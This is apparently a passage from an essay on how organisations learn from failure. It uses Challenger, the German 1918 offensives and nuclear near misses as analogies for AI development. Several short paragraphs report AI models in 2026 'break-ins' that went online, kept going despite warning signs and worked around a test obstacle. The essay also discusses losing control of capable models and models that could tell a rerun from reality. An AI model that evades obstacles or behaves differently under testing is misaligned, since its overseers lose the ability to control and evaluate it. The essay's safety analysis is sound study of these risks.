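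AI researchers are also more aware of these dangers than NASA was in 1986, which should help, though it is doubtful how much. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. Vaughan recalls that a few days later the program's manager held up a piece of foam and dismissed it as a likely cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had had 17 years to think about *Challenger*, yet Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the findings of the second investigation echoed those of the first. People can get used to visible losses too, as naval aviators did in the 1950s.

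### The German offensives of 1918

In the winter of 1917–18 the German army learned to attack as methodically as it had learned to defend a year earlier. On January 11, 1918, the high command issued *The Attack in Position Warfare*, which called for small groups of infantry to push past enemy strongpoints and leave them for the units behind. The artillery would fire for hours instead of days, to disrupt the enemy's guns and communications rather than to destroy every position. Some of the ideas came from a pamphlet by a French captain, André Laffargue. The French army had circulated it only for information, but the Germans captured a copy, translated it at once and gave it to their units.

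The army trained hard for the attack. According to Lupfer, one captain taught about 6,000 officers and noncommissioned officers to hit targets without first firing ranging shots, which would have given the attack away. The army couldn't equip all 192 of its divisions, so it designated 56 as attack divisions and gave them better rations and more equipment.

On March 21 nearly 6,000 German guns fired for five hours, and the infantry went forward through fog. They took about 140 square miles in a day. The British and French had taken 98 square miles in 140 days on the Somme in 1916, with more than ten times the casualties. On May 27 the Germans advanced 12 miles in a day against a French general who had packed his men into the front trenches.

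None of this won the war. Guns, ammunition and fresh troops couldn't keep up with the infantry, and French reinforcements arrived by truck faster than the Germans expected. The new doctrine kept the leading units attacking without relief to maintain momentum, so the best divisions suffered the worst losses. Until July, Ludendorff responded to each disappointment with another offensive somewhere else. By August the army was exhausted and had to defend large bulges in the line that it hadn't had time to fortify. The Allies still had American and British reserves and far more industrial production.

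The army had learned very well how to break into a trench line, but it had no convincing plan for turning that into victory. Georg Wetzell, the high command's head of operations in the west, listed three conditions for success in 1918: surprise, a weak point to attack, and thorough training. All three concern how to attack, and none of Lupfer's nine steps involves asking whether the objective is worth having or whether the country has the resources for it. Good results also made these questions easier to avoid, since a general who has just advanced 12 miles has little reason to think his whole approach is wrong.

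Calling this a failure to learn may be too hard on Ludendorff. American troops were arriving, the blockade was cutting off Germany's supplies, and a purely defensive strategy might also have lost the war. But if no attack could succeed, Germany needed to negotiate a settlement while its army was still strong, and an organization built to improve tactics was unlikely to learn that.

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by fixing each visible incident without examining the larger hazard. Anthropic's changes after its break-ins are real improvements, but they mostly address failures that have already happened, with models about as capable as today's. A company could eliminate such incidents and still not know whether it can control a much more capable system, a question Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for yet.

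Kroll and colleagues reject talk of "existential risk" from hypothetical future AI because, they argue, it draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems, through rushed work, bad incentives and poor communication. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this view. They resulted from a misunderstanding between two companies about internet access, and preventing them did not require a theory of superintelligence. But better communication would not have changed what the models did once they were online, and their tendency to continue despite warning signs could get worse as they become more capable.

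The two kinds of problem may therefore be more closely connected than tactics and strategy were in 1918. When a model works around a small obstacle, researchers can study the trait that would make a stronger model dangerous, but only if the developer looks for the cause of the workaround instead of just blocking it. Ludendorff's attacks also used up divisions he needed later, whereas repairing a test environment takes few resources. The repair would do harm mainly if it made the company confident enough to build the next model sooner.

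### When a hazard gives too few warnings

Organizations cannot learn from failures they have not had, and even a long safe record may not show how large the risk is. Between 1945 and 1993, when the political scientist Scott Sagan published *The Limits of Safety*, no nuclear weapon exploded by accident and no false alarm started a war. This record looked impressive but was compatible with very different levels of risk. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of 48 safe years would have been 95 percent. If the annual chance had been 1 in 100, the figure would still have been 62 percent.

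Sagan looked instead at what had nearly gone wrong. One of his cases is the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, on January 21, 1968, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been watching the American radar station at Thule, which was meant to give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. But this extra safeguard also created a new way for a war to start by accident. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the station, or a bomb had exploded near it, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would in a real attack.

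This fits the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it, and that safeguards add to the complexity. Sagan extended the argument to learning from near misses. Their causes are often ambiguous, people who fear blame report them badly or not at all, and military secrecy keeps the details from others who could use them. The Air Force had already lost another bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs over Spain in January 1966, but it continued airborne alert flights until the Thule crash.

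Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organizations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These became known as high-reliability organizations. Their leaders put safety first, and junior staff could act on their own when they saw a danger. The organizations also had backups for people as well as machines, trained constantly, and treated small errors as important information.

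La Porte replied to Sagan that the school had described how some organizations perform unusually well under difficult conditions, and had never promised freedom from accidents. That position is compatible with Perrow's view that no system is perfectly safe. The correction is fair and narrows the disagreement. The school can also point out that people and procedures caught every nuclear near miss. Sagan would answer that some were caught by luck, and it is hard to tell from the record how many.

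The optimists' examples are less encouraging for hazards that allow no mistakes. Aircraft carriers became reliable only after the Navy had lost thousands of aircraft, and air traffic control improved after fatal collisions. These organizations had many failures to learn from, each small enough for the organization to survive. They also ran fairly familiar technology, while a frontier developer replaces its most important system every few months. A developer that copies their habits without that experience can't count on the same results.

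The AI counterpart is a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again, such as losing control of a very capable model. Barkett and colleagues add that such a failure might also be too obscure for investigators to reconstruct, so even survivors might learn little from it. As with nuclear weapons, a few years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether the yearly risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. This is why David Robinson's objection to learning from periodic failures is so hard to answer.

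The nuclear comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. A developer can rerun an incident many times, as Anthropic did after its break-ins, whereas an air force can't keep crashing bombers to learn how often their bombs go off. Reruns could make up for some of the missing experience, provided that the model can't tell a rerun from a real situation and that somebody has noticed the original incident.
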